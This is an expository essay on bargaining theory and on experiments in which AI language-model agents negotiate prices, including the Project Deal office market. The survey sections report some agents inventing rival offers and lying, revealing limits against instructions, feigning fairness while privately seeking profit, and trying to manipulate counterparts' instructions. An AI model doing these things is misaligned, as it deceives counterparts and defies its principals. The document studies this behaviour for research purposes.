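Even then, some people would refuse a pact of mutual candour. A buyer with reservation price *v* expects *v*²/400 dollars if everybody is candid and, if *v* is at least 25, (*v* − 25)²/200 if everybody shades. Shading is better for him once *v* is above about 85, because very keen buyers gain the most by hiding how much they would pay. It is also better for sellers with limits below about 15. The pact would therefore appeal more to a firm that makes thousands of different purchases, and can sign up before it knows how keen it will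 be on each, than to someone who already knows he badly wants a particular bicycle.

### Shading as a convention

Other rules besides those above are also stable. If every buyer bids zero and every seller asks 100, nobody trades, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for this game, ranging from the most efficient possible to no trade at all. The right amount of shading depends on how much the other side shades, so shading is partly a coordination convention.

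People seem to be fairly good at finding a workable amount of shading. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large portion of the available gains, and their behaviour roughly fitted the rules in which offers rise in a straight line with reservation prices. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), participants' offers over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. An agent that shaded twice as much as people do could therefore make both sides miss sales, even if it never lied, until one of them adjusted.

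### Why concessions come in steps

Outside the laboratory, bargainers usually open far apart and move closer in steps, rather than making one sealed offer, and each side learns from the size and timing of the other's steps. A buyer who stands to gain 30 dollars loses more from a week's delay than one who stands to gain 3, so holding out is a fairly believable sign of having little to gain. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), the parties reveal their positions gradually, and faster when they lose more from delay.

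Shrinking concessions work in a similar way. A buyer who raises his offer from 30 to 45, then to 52, then to 54 suggests that he is approaching his limit. He may be pretending, but the seller has learned something without the buyer stating his limit, and the buyer can still stop raising his offer.

A negotiator who concedes too quickly gives away their limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five language models with private reservation prices, the limits beyond which they should not trade. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash closed an average of 67 per cent of the gap between its last offer and its limit in each round, while OpenAI's o3 closed 47 per cent. With a limit of 70 dollars and an opening offer of 10, Gemini would go to about 50 and then 63 at that rate, and o3 to 38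 and then 53. Where a profitable deal was possible, Gemini reached one 86.4 per cent of the time and kept 24.3 per cent of the surplus, while o3 reached one 98 per cent of the time and kept 47.2 per cent.

The accommodating buyer did not close more deals. As a seller, o3 opened with the highest prices, about three times its limit, but also conceded fastest and reached agreement most often. Opening high and then giving way seems to have helped both sides find a price. But a comparison of five models, all now superseded, cannot separate the effect of concessions from that of the models' other differences, and Bergemann and colleagues had told every model to open high and make smaller concessions over time.

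### What no bargaining procedure can do

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can recover all of the 2.61 dollars that mutual shading wastes. Their result applies when each party knows its own reservation price but not the other's, the two prices are independent, and each could lie anywhere within a range that overlaps the other's. It also requires that both parties care only about their expected gain, that either can refuse to take part, and that no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no procedure in which both sides pursue their own interests can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

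The proof covers every possible procedure because of a result called the revelation principle. For any set of bargaining rules, we can imagine a coordinator who asks each party in confidence for its reservation price, works out what that party would have done under the rules, and carries out the result. Nobody gains by lying to the coordinator, because the coordinator already does the shading for them. In the sealed-bid sale, the coordinator would approve only trades with a surplus of at least 25 dollars and set the price at (*v* + *c* + 50)/3, which for the bicycle is again 53.33. So the proof need only consider coordinators to whom people report honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that none of them can approve every worthwhile trade without making someone expect a loss.

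They also showed that, for reservation prices spread evenly between 0 and 100, no procedure beats the 14.06 dollars that the parties expect when both shade. The 14.81 with a candid buyer doesn't contradict this, because that buyer is not pursuing his own interest. The loss comes from the temptation to misreport, not from lack of skill, so faster haggling, cleverer agents or a neutral mediator cannot remove it. An outsider could remove it with a subsidy, but the subsidy would have to average 16.67 dollars per encounter, as much as the entire gain from trade.

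A profit-seeking intermediary reduces the gains from trade further. A broker who controls the sale profits most by allowing it only when the surplus is at least 50 dollars, buying from the seller at *v* − 50 and selling to the buyer at *c* + 50. The total gain then falls to 8.33 dollars, of which the broker expects half and the buyer and seller 2.08 each. A platform that supplied the agents for both sides would have a motive to do this if nobody could trade without it.

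The theorem establishes that some loss is unavoidable, but the loss need not be large. In the example, shading still leaves 84 per cent of the ideal gain, and *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a proof by Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang that the best feasible procedure always secures at least half. The loss can also disappear when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. If the seller's limit can only be 10 or 40 dollars and the buyer's only 0 or 30, a fixed price of 20 produces every worthwhile sale and nobody has a reason to lie. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) shows that full efficiency can also be possible when the value people place on having an object and money together isn't simply the sum of the values they place on each.

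### Proof in place of trust

The theorem also assumes that nobody can check a reported reservation price, but sometimes people can. The seller can show the student the dealer's written offer of 40 dollars, and the student can show the seller the shop's price of 70 dollars for an equally good bicycle. If both limits are proven, neither party can misstate theirs. They still have to agree on how to divide the surplus, but a rule such as meeting in the middle would give them all of it, 16.67 dollars on average.

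People with strong positions will volunteer proof of their limits. A buyer with a limit of 45 would be glad to show it, while one with a limit of 95 would rather not. Once proof is easy to give, refusing to give it starts to look like an admission of a high limit, so keen buyers find it harder to hide how much they would pay, even if nobody makes them disclose it.

Negotiating agents could let people prove more than they can now. An inventor who describes an idea to an investor cannot take it back if the investor declines to pay, so inventors keep quiet and worthwhile deals fail. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both parties send agents into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that outsiders cannot read. Under this proposal, if the hardware is secure, neither party learns more about the other's secret than the final result reveals. *Security awareness in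 LLM agents* (2026) explains that the system releases the invention and the payment commitment together if the agents reach a deal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests that bargainers could share their valuations in a similar environment, knowing that the agents would forget them afterwards and that nobody could use the information to build a reputation.

These schemes deal well with leaks but do less about misreporting, because an agent can inspect an invention but not how much the student wants a bicycle. Suppose his agent proves that it always bids the limit in its mandate, the written statement of what it may offer, accept, reveal and say for him. He can still write 55 in the mandate, the amount he would have bid himself, instead of 70. The agent is then candid, but the student is shading as before. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about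 personalised prices: verifiable evidence can distinguish real restraint from cheap talk, but only inside a clearly defined boundary. To make candour safe, the boundary would have to include the principal's actual alternatives, such as the shop's price, as well as the agent's instructions. An AI intermediary trusted with both sides' secrets would face the same problem, since it would depend on what the principals chose to tell it.

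### What a hint is for

People also protect themselves by leaving things unsaid. Hints are slower than plain statements and easier to misunderstand, so their popularity needs explaining. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) starts with a driver who has run a red light and is wondering whether to bribe the police officer. A corrupt officer would accept the bribe, but an honest one would arrest him. Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $150 and an arrest $1,050, and 30 per cent of officers are honest.

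| The driver | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Offers 50 dollars openly | 50 | 1,050 | 350 |
| Asks if they could "take care of it here" | 50 | 150 | 80 |

The hint gets the best result from each officer only if the two respond to it differently. In Pinker and colleagues' model, each officer acts on a remark when it is direct enough to pass a threshold. If both officers have the same chance of acting on any given remark, a hint is never best. The driver should then be fully explicit when the share of honest officers is below (ticket − bribe)/(arrest − bribe), which is 10 per cent here, and say nothing when it is above that. A hint is best if the corrupt officer's threshold is lower than the honest officer's. This is plausible, because an honest officer has to prove the charge, and innocent drivers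 sometimes say similar things.

Like the driver, a bargainer often does not know whether the listener is cooperative or antagonistic, which is the general case described in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010). Suppose the seller has come down to 60 dollars and the student has offered 50. If the seller says it would be a shame to lose the sale over ten dollars, a cooperative student will suggest 55, while a tough one has no new figure to hold her to. If she says outright that she would take 55, the tough student can treat that as her new asking price and propose splitting the difference again.

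People may hint even when a refusal would lose them no money. Pinker and colleagues describe a restaurant critic who had to bribe his way to a table without a reservation and was so anxious that he resorted to lines such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation." A refusal would only have embarrassed him. They attribute the embarrassment to a clash between kinds of relationship. A head waiter normally decides who sits where, but an open bribe treats him as a partner in a trade. A hint lets both act as if the usual relationship still holds.

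Pinker and colleagues use common knowledge to explain why people drop hints that fool nobody. Something is common knowledge when each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know, and so on. When Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both understand what he meant, but she may wonder if he thinks she missed the point, and he may wonder if she thinks he missed the refusal. That small doubt is enough for them to stay friends. If he had asked her plainly for sex, neither could pretend he hadn't, and he could not take it back. Plain statements are also easier to pass on, because someone who wasn't there can repeat them without having to explain the tone of voice.

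The account is persuasive, but it rests on a model and familiar examples. Pinker and colleagues left most of its predictions for others to test, including the prediction that people will feel less awkward after refusing a hint than after refusing an open offer.

### Giving offence by accident

A direct agent may not notice how a remark affects the person hearing it. *Defecting by Accident*, a 2010 LessWrong post by lionhearted, describes the human version. At the end of a presentation, someone objects that the team lacks the money and expertise for the plan, and asks how it would get round this. The question is sensible, but it makes the presenter look foolish in front of colleagues, and the questioner has made a minor enemy without meaning to. Lionhearted calls this defecting by accident because the speaker gains standing at another person's expense, as a player gains by defecting in the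 prisoner's dilemma, but without having decided that the gain is worth the consequences. The post recommends raising the matter in private, or praising the idea and asking how the team might find the money.

The bicycle buyer's agent makes the same mistake when it tells the seller she has obviously padded her price. They both already know she has, but saying so treats an ordinary practice as wrongdoing, and she may refuse a price she would otherwise have accepted. An agent with ordinary goals could face the sanctions people reserve for norm-breakers and gain nothing.

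Many readers agreed with the post, but others objected to its suggested wording. Lionhearted had proposed that a person correcting a spelling mistake send a friendly note saying the error was easy to make. One reader, Alicorn, found this style tedious and slightly condescending, and preferred a short "Fixed, thanks" in reply to a correction. When lionhearted urged her to try more politeness because it might change her life, she replied that the advice irritated her. Another reader, siduri, said it was irritating because it implied that Alicorn was struggling socially and that lionhearted was the expert. Several readers pointed out that the post was about offending people by accident and was itself doing so.

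Some objections were more fundamental. One reader doubted that rudeness was defection, since nobody had broken an agreement. Another argued that people exploit politeness. For example, a presenter can leave out the budget, and colleagues who feel they must call the idea amazing before asking about the budget have already conceded that the idea is good. Bluntness can also be a sign of closeness, as among friends who trade insults.

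The exchange is anecdotal, and nobody in it measured the effect of tact, but it shows that what counts as polite depends on the setting. An agent that adds the same warm phrases to every message could irritate a dealer who just wants a price as much as a blunt agent would offend a neighbour selling a child's old bicycle.

### If every hint became an offer

Suppose an agent replies to the seller's remark about losing the sale by asking, "Do you mean that you would accept 55?" She can say yes, which gives the student a new figure to bargain down from, or no, which commits her to a position she was trying to leave. Either way, she can no longer hint at a concession while staying free to withdraw it. The agent need not be hostile, or even blunt by its designers' standards, to have this effect, since asking for clarification is usually good manners in an assistant. A complete written record would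 have a similar effect, because either principal could later quote a tentative remark as if it had been an offer.

Some people would gain from plainer talk. Newcomers and foreigners miss hints that regulars catch, and some deals fail because neither side realises that the other is willing to compromise. Agents acting for both sides could also let each party retreat from a concession without relying on hints. A neutral program could propose a price to each party in private and announce the answers only if both were yes, so a party that accepted would reveal nothing to one that refused.

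If the price doesn't depend on anything the parties have said, neither can gain by answering dishonestly. In the example with reservation prices between 0 and 100 dollars, a single proposal of 50 dollars produces a sale whenever the buyer's limit is at least 50 and the seller's is at most 50. This happens a quarter of the time, with an average surplus of 50 dollars, so the expected total surplus is 12.50 dollars. That is 1.56 dollars less than the parties expect from skilful shading, but nobody has to bluff, hint or take offence. The proposal has to come from outside the negotiation, though. If the program took the midpoint of earlier offers, the seller would go back to opening high and the buyer to opening low.

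## How do AI agents bargain compared with people?

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained an early program that haggled in written English. Two players had to divide some books, hats and balls, which each player valued differently. A player could score at most 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The program first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human conversations. A copy then practised against the unchanged original, and the training rewarded the copy for the points it won.

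*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which an agent trained this way claimed all three balls and the only hat, worth 8 points to it. Its partner answered "deal" and kept two books that were worth nothing to it, although the hat alone would have brought it 7 points. The partner had learned from human conversations, about 80 per cent of which ended in agreement, so it agreed to almost anything and the first agent had never needed to compromise.

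Chawla and colleagues' first agent learned to be stubborn because its practice partner was too agreeable, so its stubbornness was no sign that it understood the game. People gave way less easily than that partner, and in about 100 conversations they walked away from the agent 19.8 per cent of the time. When two copies of the agent bargained with each other, they averaged about one point each, which implies that they reached a deal roughly one time in six. The researchers then used this agent as the practice partner for a second one, which was also rewarded only for its own points. The second agent got nothing whenever the talks stalled, so it learned to give way. People walked away from it 9.7 per cent of the time and averaged 6.2 points instead of 4.7, while the second agent scored no lower than the first.

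Most negotiating agents now run on general-purpose language models, which can bargain without special training. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether these agents are more direct than people or see the strategic structure of a negotiation more clearly.

### Generous offers

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents play the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents each to everyone. Chips of other colours were worth between 10 cents and a dollar, and each player knew only their own values. Players took turns proposing trades, with three turns each, and the other two accepted or refused at the same time. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

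The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games for real money. They gave the same chips and values to groups of agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. Each group contained only one kind of player. A group's score was its total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off. In the version with three colours, people reached 59 per cent and GPT-4o reached 62 per cent. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42 to 45 per cent and the Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 per cent.

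GPT-4o and the human players got similar totals but bargained differently. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, usually at some profit to themselves, and the other players often refused. The language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, in extreme cases five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Their counterparts, which ran on the same model, usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and their counterparts often refused.

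To see why these styles matter, suppose a player values blue chips at 90 cents and wants to buy some with green ones. The other two players' values for blue chips are equally likely to be anything from 10 cents to a dollar, and both accept any swap that makes them money.

| Offer | Gain if someone accepts | Chance that someone accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 green for 8 blue | $2.20 | 83% | $1.82 |
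| 10 green for 10 blue | $4.00 | 69% | $2.77 |
| 9 green for 10 blue | $4.50 | 63% | $2.82 |

A Bayesian agent makes this calculation for every possible swap. After each reply, it rules out any values inconsistent with that reply and recalculates. Here it would offer nine chips for ten. People favour the equal swap, which is an obvious focal point and needs no arithmetic. That swap costs this player only about five cents, while the generous offer costs a dollar.

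The language models also traded too readily, and agents that accepted most offers often lacked the chips to take better ones later. Qian and colleagues describe a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10, and who gained $1.80 by trading nine red for nine blue. On the next turn somebody offered ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

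In a house sale, the same model could be generous as the seller and tough as the buyer. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared earlier negotiations between people with new ones between two copies of the same model, 100 for each of four models. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire $10,000 surplus. Copies of o4-mini settled at about $226,300 and those of GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. With every model, the buyer's offers started at around $225,000, and the seller came down most or all of the way to that price.

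### How well do agents use their position?

A skilled bargainer should get a better price with a good fallback option and plenty of time. Shah and colleagues varied both. When the agents had details of the house and its neighbourhood, three of the four models reached the same median price whether the seller's position was strong or weak. The fourth, o4-mini, sold for less from a strong position (226,300 dollars) than from a weak one (235,000 dollars). The researchers concluded that better models do not bargain better. But all four were small OpenAI models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models, even those available at the time.

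Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested a wider range of models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents representing a manufacturer and a shop. Each unit costs the manufacturer 30 dollars to make, and the shop sells it for 60. The two sides bargain for up to ten rounds over the order size and the total payment. Customers will want about 80 units or about 40, and only the shop knows which. The best order size would give the two sides a joint expected profit of about 2,160 dollars if demand is high and 960 if it is low, so a shop that expects high demand has good reason to hide it.

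Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium rather than with people. This is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own, given its beliefs, and each side revises its beliefs sensibly after seeing what the other does. Two parties playing this equilibrium would need 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and, ignoring delay, achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible profit. However, their instructions specified that each extra round would cut the value of a deal by between 10 and 60 per cent, depending on the condition and the side. After this loss, they kept 66 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium.

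Stronger models did better in most respects, contrary to what Shah and colleagues concluded. Each company's best model averaged 98.9 per cent of the possible profit before delay, and the weakest tier averaged 91 per cent. The weakest tier also agreed to deals that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them, while the best models never did so when bargaining with their own copies. Buyers that overestimated their revenue made most of the mistakes. For example, a shop that orders 80 units might expect to sell them all for 4,800 dollars and agree to pay 4,700. But some weeks it will have units left over, so its expected revenue is only about 4,560 dollars.

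The agents' play matched the outline of the theory better than its details. When the manufacturer's agent made the first offer, the orders it proposed averaged 60.5 units, roughly midway between the two levels of demand. In equilibrium, it would offer terms that only a shop with high demand would accept, and so find out which type it was facing. Agents for shops with high demand sometimes pretended that demand was low, as the theory predicts. But they did so least often when delay was most costly to them, which is when the theory predicts it most. Liang and Xu interpret this as agents using robust rules of thumb instead of exact strategy, which also fairly describes how people bargain.

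The agents divided the profit more evenly than the equilibrium did. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 13 per cent of the profit, but AI buyers got 40 per cent. When delay hurt the seller more, the equilibrium gave the buyer 91 per cent, and AI buyers got 71 per cent. Results differed widely between companies. In negotiations between two copies of the same model, Qwen3-Max as buyer took 91 per cent of the profit on average, while GPT-5.2 as buyer took 38 per cent.

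When the three companies' best models bargained with one another, Gemini 3 Pro got the best result in both roles, although its results as a buyer were the furthest from the equilibrium. It used the familiar human tactic of opening high, first claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the profit, and ended up with 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. An equilibrium strategy is only sure to be the best reply to a counterpart that also plays the equilibrium, and a more extreme opening earns more against a counterpart that concedes too easily.

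Stronger models did not always get better terms. They did within OpenAI's range and in Project Deal, an in-house marketplace where agents traded for Anthropic's employees. But Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the profit when it sold to the other companies' best models. Someone who picks an agent for its general ability could therefore still end up with one that sells poorly.

### Against trained negotiators

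Unlike these experiments, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had people and agents bargain with each other, using exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school. The exercises also went beyond haggling over a single price. In a job negotiation, for instance, a recruiter might care most about the start date and a candidate about the salary. If each gives way on what matters less to them, both gain. The researchers measured this joint gain, the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining that Schelling set aside, separately from the share that each side took.

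In one such exercise, 23 pairs of students who were finishing the course achieved an average of 87.4 per cent of the largest possible joint surplus. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also beat the students. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 did worse than the students, with about 80 per cent each. The researchers then added software that made an agent track what its counterpart seemed to want and plan each round before writing a message. With this help, no model did significantly worse than the students, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3 per cent. The models that had already done best gained little.

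GPT-5 then bargained with students. In 89 sessions, it bought a property from a student, and in another 55, it negotiated the terms of a job, with the student as either the candidate or the recruiter. Before the job negotiation, the students had lessons in the skill it required, trading one issue against another. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched or exceeded the students' performance.

This is much stronger evidence of skill than the house sale, because the counterparts were real people with recent training. But the students were bargaining for course credit, feedback and a chance in a lottery, and each negotiation lasted at most six rounds. The researchers also began with 326 models and kept only 13, dropping any that could not reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed, or could not complete a job negotiation without accepting less than their fallback option. A firm that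 picks a model at random may get one that fails at both.

### Candour and lies

In the house sale, some agents spoke more plainly than people. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. When the agents could exchange only numbers, sellers running on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini again lowered their price to their limit early. Both models' negotiations typically ended at $225,000, while the other two models' ended at about $226,000 and $228,000. One-sided candour also hurts the candid side in the sealed-bid model, but in the house sale it was a mistake, because no principal had chosen it.

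The same agents could also be less honest than people. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented a fallback option, such as another offer, in 7 per cent of negotiations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano and 3 per cent for people. The agents also rarely used the most common human approach, which was to draw the other side out with attentive questions. People did this in 30 per cent of negotiations, compared with less than 5 per cent for each model.

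Stronger models are not reliably more truthful. When Zhu and colleagues had a judge assess the agents' honesty, the lie rate was 39.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI's Grok models had rates in the single digits or low double digits. These figures depend on what the judge counted as a lie, which is hard to decide in bargaining, where everyone expects some bluffing. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI negotiators plainly state what people would leave unsaid.

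Liang and Xu compared what agents said to each other with the models' private reasoning. Some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit. The frequency varied by company and by whether the agent was buying or selling. People do the same, and appealing to fairness is an old haggling tactic that the agents seem to have picked up along with the language of bargaining.

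The agents' words may not have mattered much to the outcome. When Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment and allowed only numerical offers, agents still reached a deal 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent when they could talk. The buyer's share changed detectably for only four of the nine models. Most of the companies' characteristic styles must therefore lie in the offers, so a very polite agent may still make very hard offers.

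### Warmth as a setting

A principal can also give an agent a personality. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract or the terms of a job. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the competition took place in February 2025 and OpenAI supplied the models.

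Warm agents, meaning friendly and sympathetic ones, did better on every main measure. They reached more deals, gained more from them and left their counterparts more satisfied. This contradicted many entrants' assumption that there was no point in being nice to a machine. Dominant agents, which pressed their own interests hard, were good at claiming a large share when they reached a deal. Conversations with thanks, positive remarks and questions were more likely to end in agreement, while long conversations were more likely to end in deadlock.

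MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and pleasing its counterparts.

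The other agents walked away from "The Art of the Deal" without anyone organising them. This sanction works even if its target feels no shame. It is unclear whether the agents were punishing rudeness or just turning down bad offers.

Agents that prepared carefully also did well. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. The agent that earned the most points in multi-issue negotiations prepared similarly and had instructions to hide its reasoning from the other side. Its counterparts were among the most satisfied in the competition. Some other agents tried to manipulate their counterparts' instructions, a tactic with no close human equivalent.

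Warmth was associated with success but may not have caused it, since the people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other respects. The overall ranking also counted the counterpart's satisfaction, which favours a pleasant agent. And each negotiation was a single encounter between two AI agents. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

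Evidence on whether warmth helps human negotiators is mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite one study in which a warm style led to worse financial results in haggling over a fixed amount, and another in which displays of positive emotion helped to close deals. They propose using AI agents to find out when warmth helps, because researchers can set an agent's warmth and dominance separately and hold them steady. An agent can be extremely warm and extremely dominant at the same time, and stay that way with a hostile counterpart, which very few people can do. It also doesn't carry a bad mood into the next negotiation.

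Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that the settings are imprecise and that the same instruction may affect different models differently. They also leave open whether people respond to an agent's warmth as they would to a person's. People who do may misread it. Staying friendly through a hard negotiation shows a little about how a person is likely to behave later, but an agent's friendliness shows only that it was instructed to be friendly, and it may also have been instructed to get as much value as possible.

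### What counts as bargaining well?

These studies judge bargaining by different standards, which matter as much as the results. Suppose an agent buys the used bicycle for 41 dollars from the seller who would have accepted 40, on behalf of the student who would have paid 70. Qian and colleagues measured total gain, so they would call the deal perfect, because the sale realised the whole surplus of 30 dollars. Zhu and colleagues would agree, and would add that the agent took 97 per cent of the surplus for the student. Shah and colleagues used the human result as their model, and would find the price far too close to one end of the range. In Vaccaro's competition, the agent would earn points for the price but might lose some for the seller's opinion of it. Liang and Xu would ask how much delay would hurt each side. If the seller had to leave town that evening and the student was in no hurry,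 41 dollars might be about right.

An agent can bargain differently from a person and still serve its principal very well. It can also settle at the price people usually reach because it conceded too much, when it could easily have got a better one. Likeness to people is the more useful standard for predicting whether human conventions will survive, but a student who sends an agent to buy a bicycle cares about the price.

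The results also depend on the age of the models. The generous traders in the chip game ran on models released in May 2024. Qian and colleagues tried two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades. The later studies used stronger models, which were not typically soft bargainers. GPT-5.2 kept 62 per cent of the profit when it sold to a copy of itself, Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming nearly everything, and GPT-5 did about as well as the business students it bargained with. Newer models have since replaced these too.

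So far, agents bargain differently from people, but not more clearly. Several of the older models are softer than people, as is Qwen3-Max, a newer model, when it sells. The differences vary with the model, the role and the instructions, and the best agents have become skilled by doing much of what good human negotiators do: opening high, preparing well, staying pleasant and not revealing their limits. The Bayesian agent comes closest to a negotiator that understands the strategic structure clearly and considers nothing else. But it can play only one game, and it faced only other Bayesian agents, which accept any profit, however small. The experiment therefore didn't test how it would do against people, who sometimes reject a profitable offer because it is insulting.

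Qian and colleagues raise two possibilities for markets where people and agents mix. People who discover that agents concede easily may start to bargain harder with them, and people who deal repeatedly with agents that take all they can may give up their habit of offering fair trades. Their experiment could not test either idea, because its human players dealt only with other people.

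## Who gains when people send agents to bargain for them?

In most laboratory studies of bargaining, researchers tell each agent exactly what everything is worth. A real principal has to explain what she wants, perhaps vaguely, and then live with the deal. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had its employees use agents to trade their own belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes this market, in which agents represented both sides.

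### An office market

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part. Claude interviewed each one for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

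The agents met in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service. A program picked agents at random to take a turn, and each could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. They could not consult the people they represented, even about a final price, and Anthropic stresses that it does not recommend this outside an experiment. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from a stock of more than 500 items. People then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

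The agents haggled in familiar ways. One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like a luckless cowboy, and it said it wanted a bicycle and could spend up to $100. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. Rowan's agent mentioned the repairs the bike needed and suggested that they "meet in the middle" at $55, although neither side had named a lower price. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and they had a deal. Revealing its budget seems to have done the buyer's agent little harm, perhaps because every agent had the same $100.

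### One bicycle, two prices

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they had filled in a survey.

In Anthropic's experiment, people closed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. In an ordinary market, people with better agents might also own better things, so a simple comparison of their earnings would be misleading. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so it could compare the same person's results under each model, with the same belongings and instructions. The figure does not show that better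 agents increase trade overall. Each item can go to only one buyer, so some of the extra deals may have been ones that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made.

Anthropic compared the prices of 44 items that Opus had sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. The folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and several interested agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

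A broader analysis used all 782 deals from the four markets to estimate the effect of the model on both sides at once:

price = usual price of the item + difference between markets + 2.68 if Opus sells − 2.45 if Opus buys

The information comes from the 161 items that sold more than once, because an item that sold once has nothing to be compared with. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect is worth about an eighth of the mean price. Suppose two Haiku agents would trade some item for $20. The estimates then imply these prices:

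| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

If Opus costs a dollar more per deal, the seller gains $1.68 by upgrading and the buyer gains $1.45, whatever the other side uses. But if both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents and each has spent an extra dollar, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The two dollars go to the company that supplies the agents. Paying for better agents benefits buyers and sellers as a group only if those agents find worthwhile trades that weaker ones would miss.

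The estimates are imprecise, and the seller's advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 cents to $5. Anthropic also warns that completed deals are not a random sample, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling. Items averaged $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, a gap of $5.55. The estimated gap for the same item is only $2.45, so much of the difference in averages may reflect differences in the items sold.

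It is also hard to know how far the prices would carry over to other markets. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues, using agents the company made and money it gave them. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive or adversarial. A car dealer's agent would have much more reason to exploit a weak counterpart.

### Would the losers notice?

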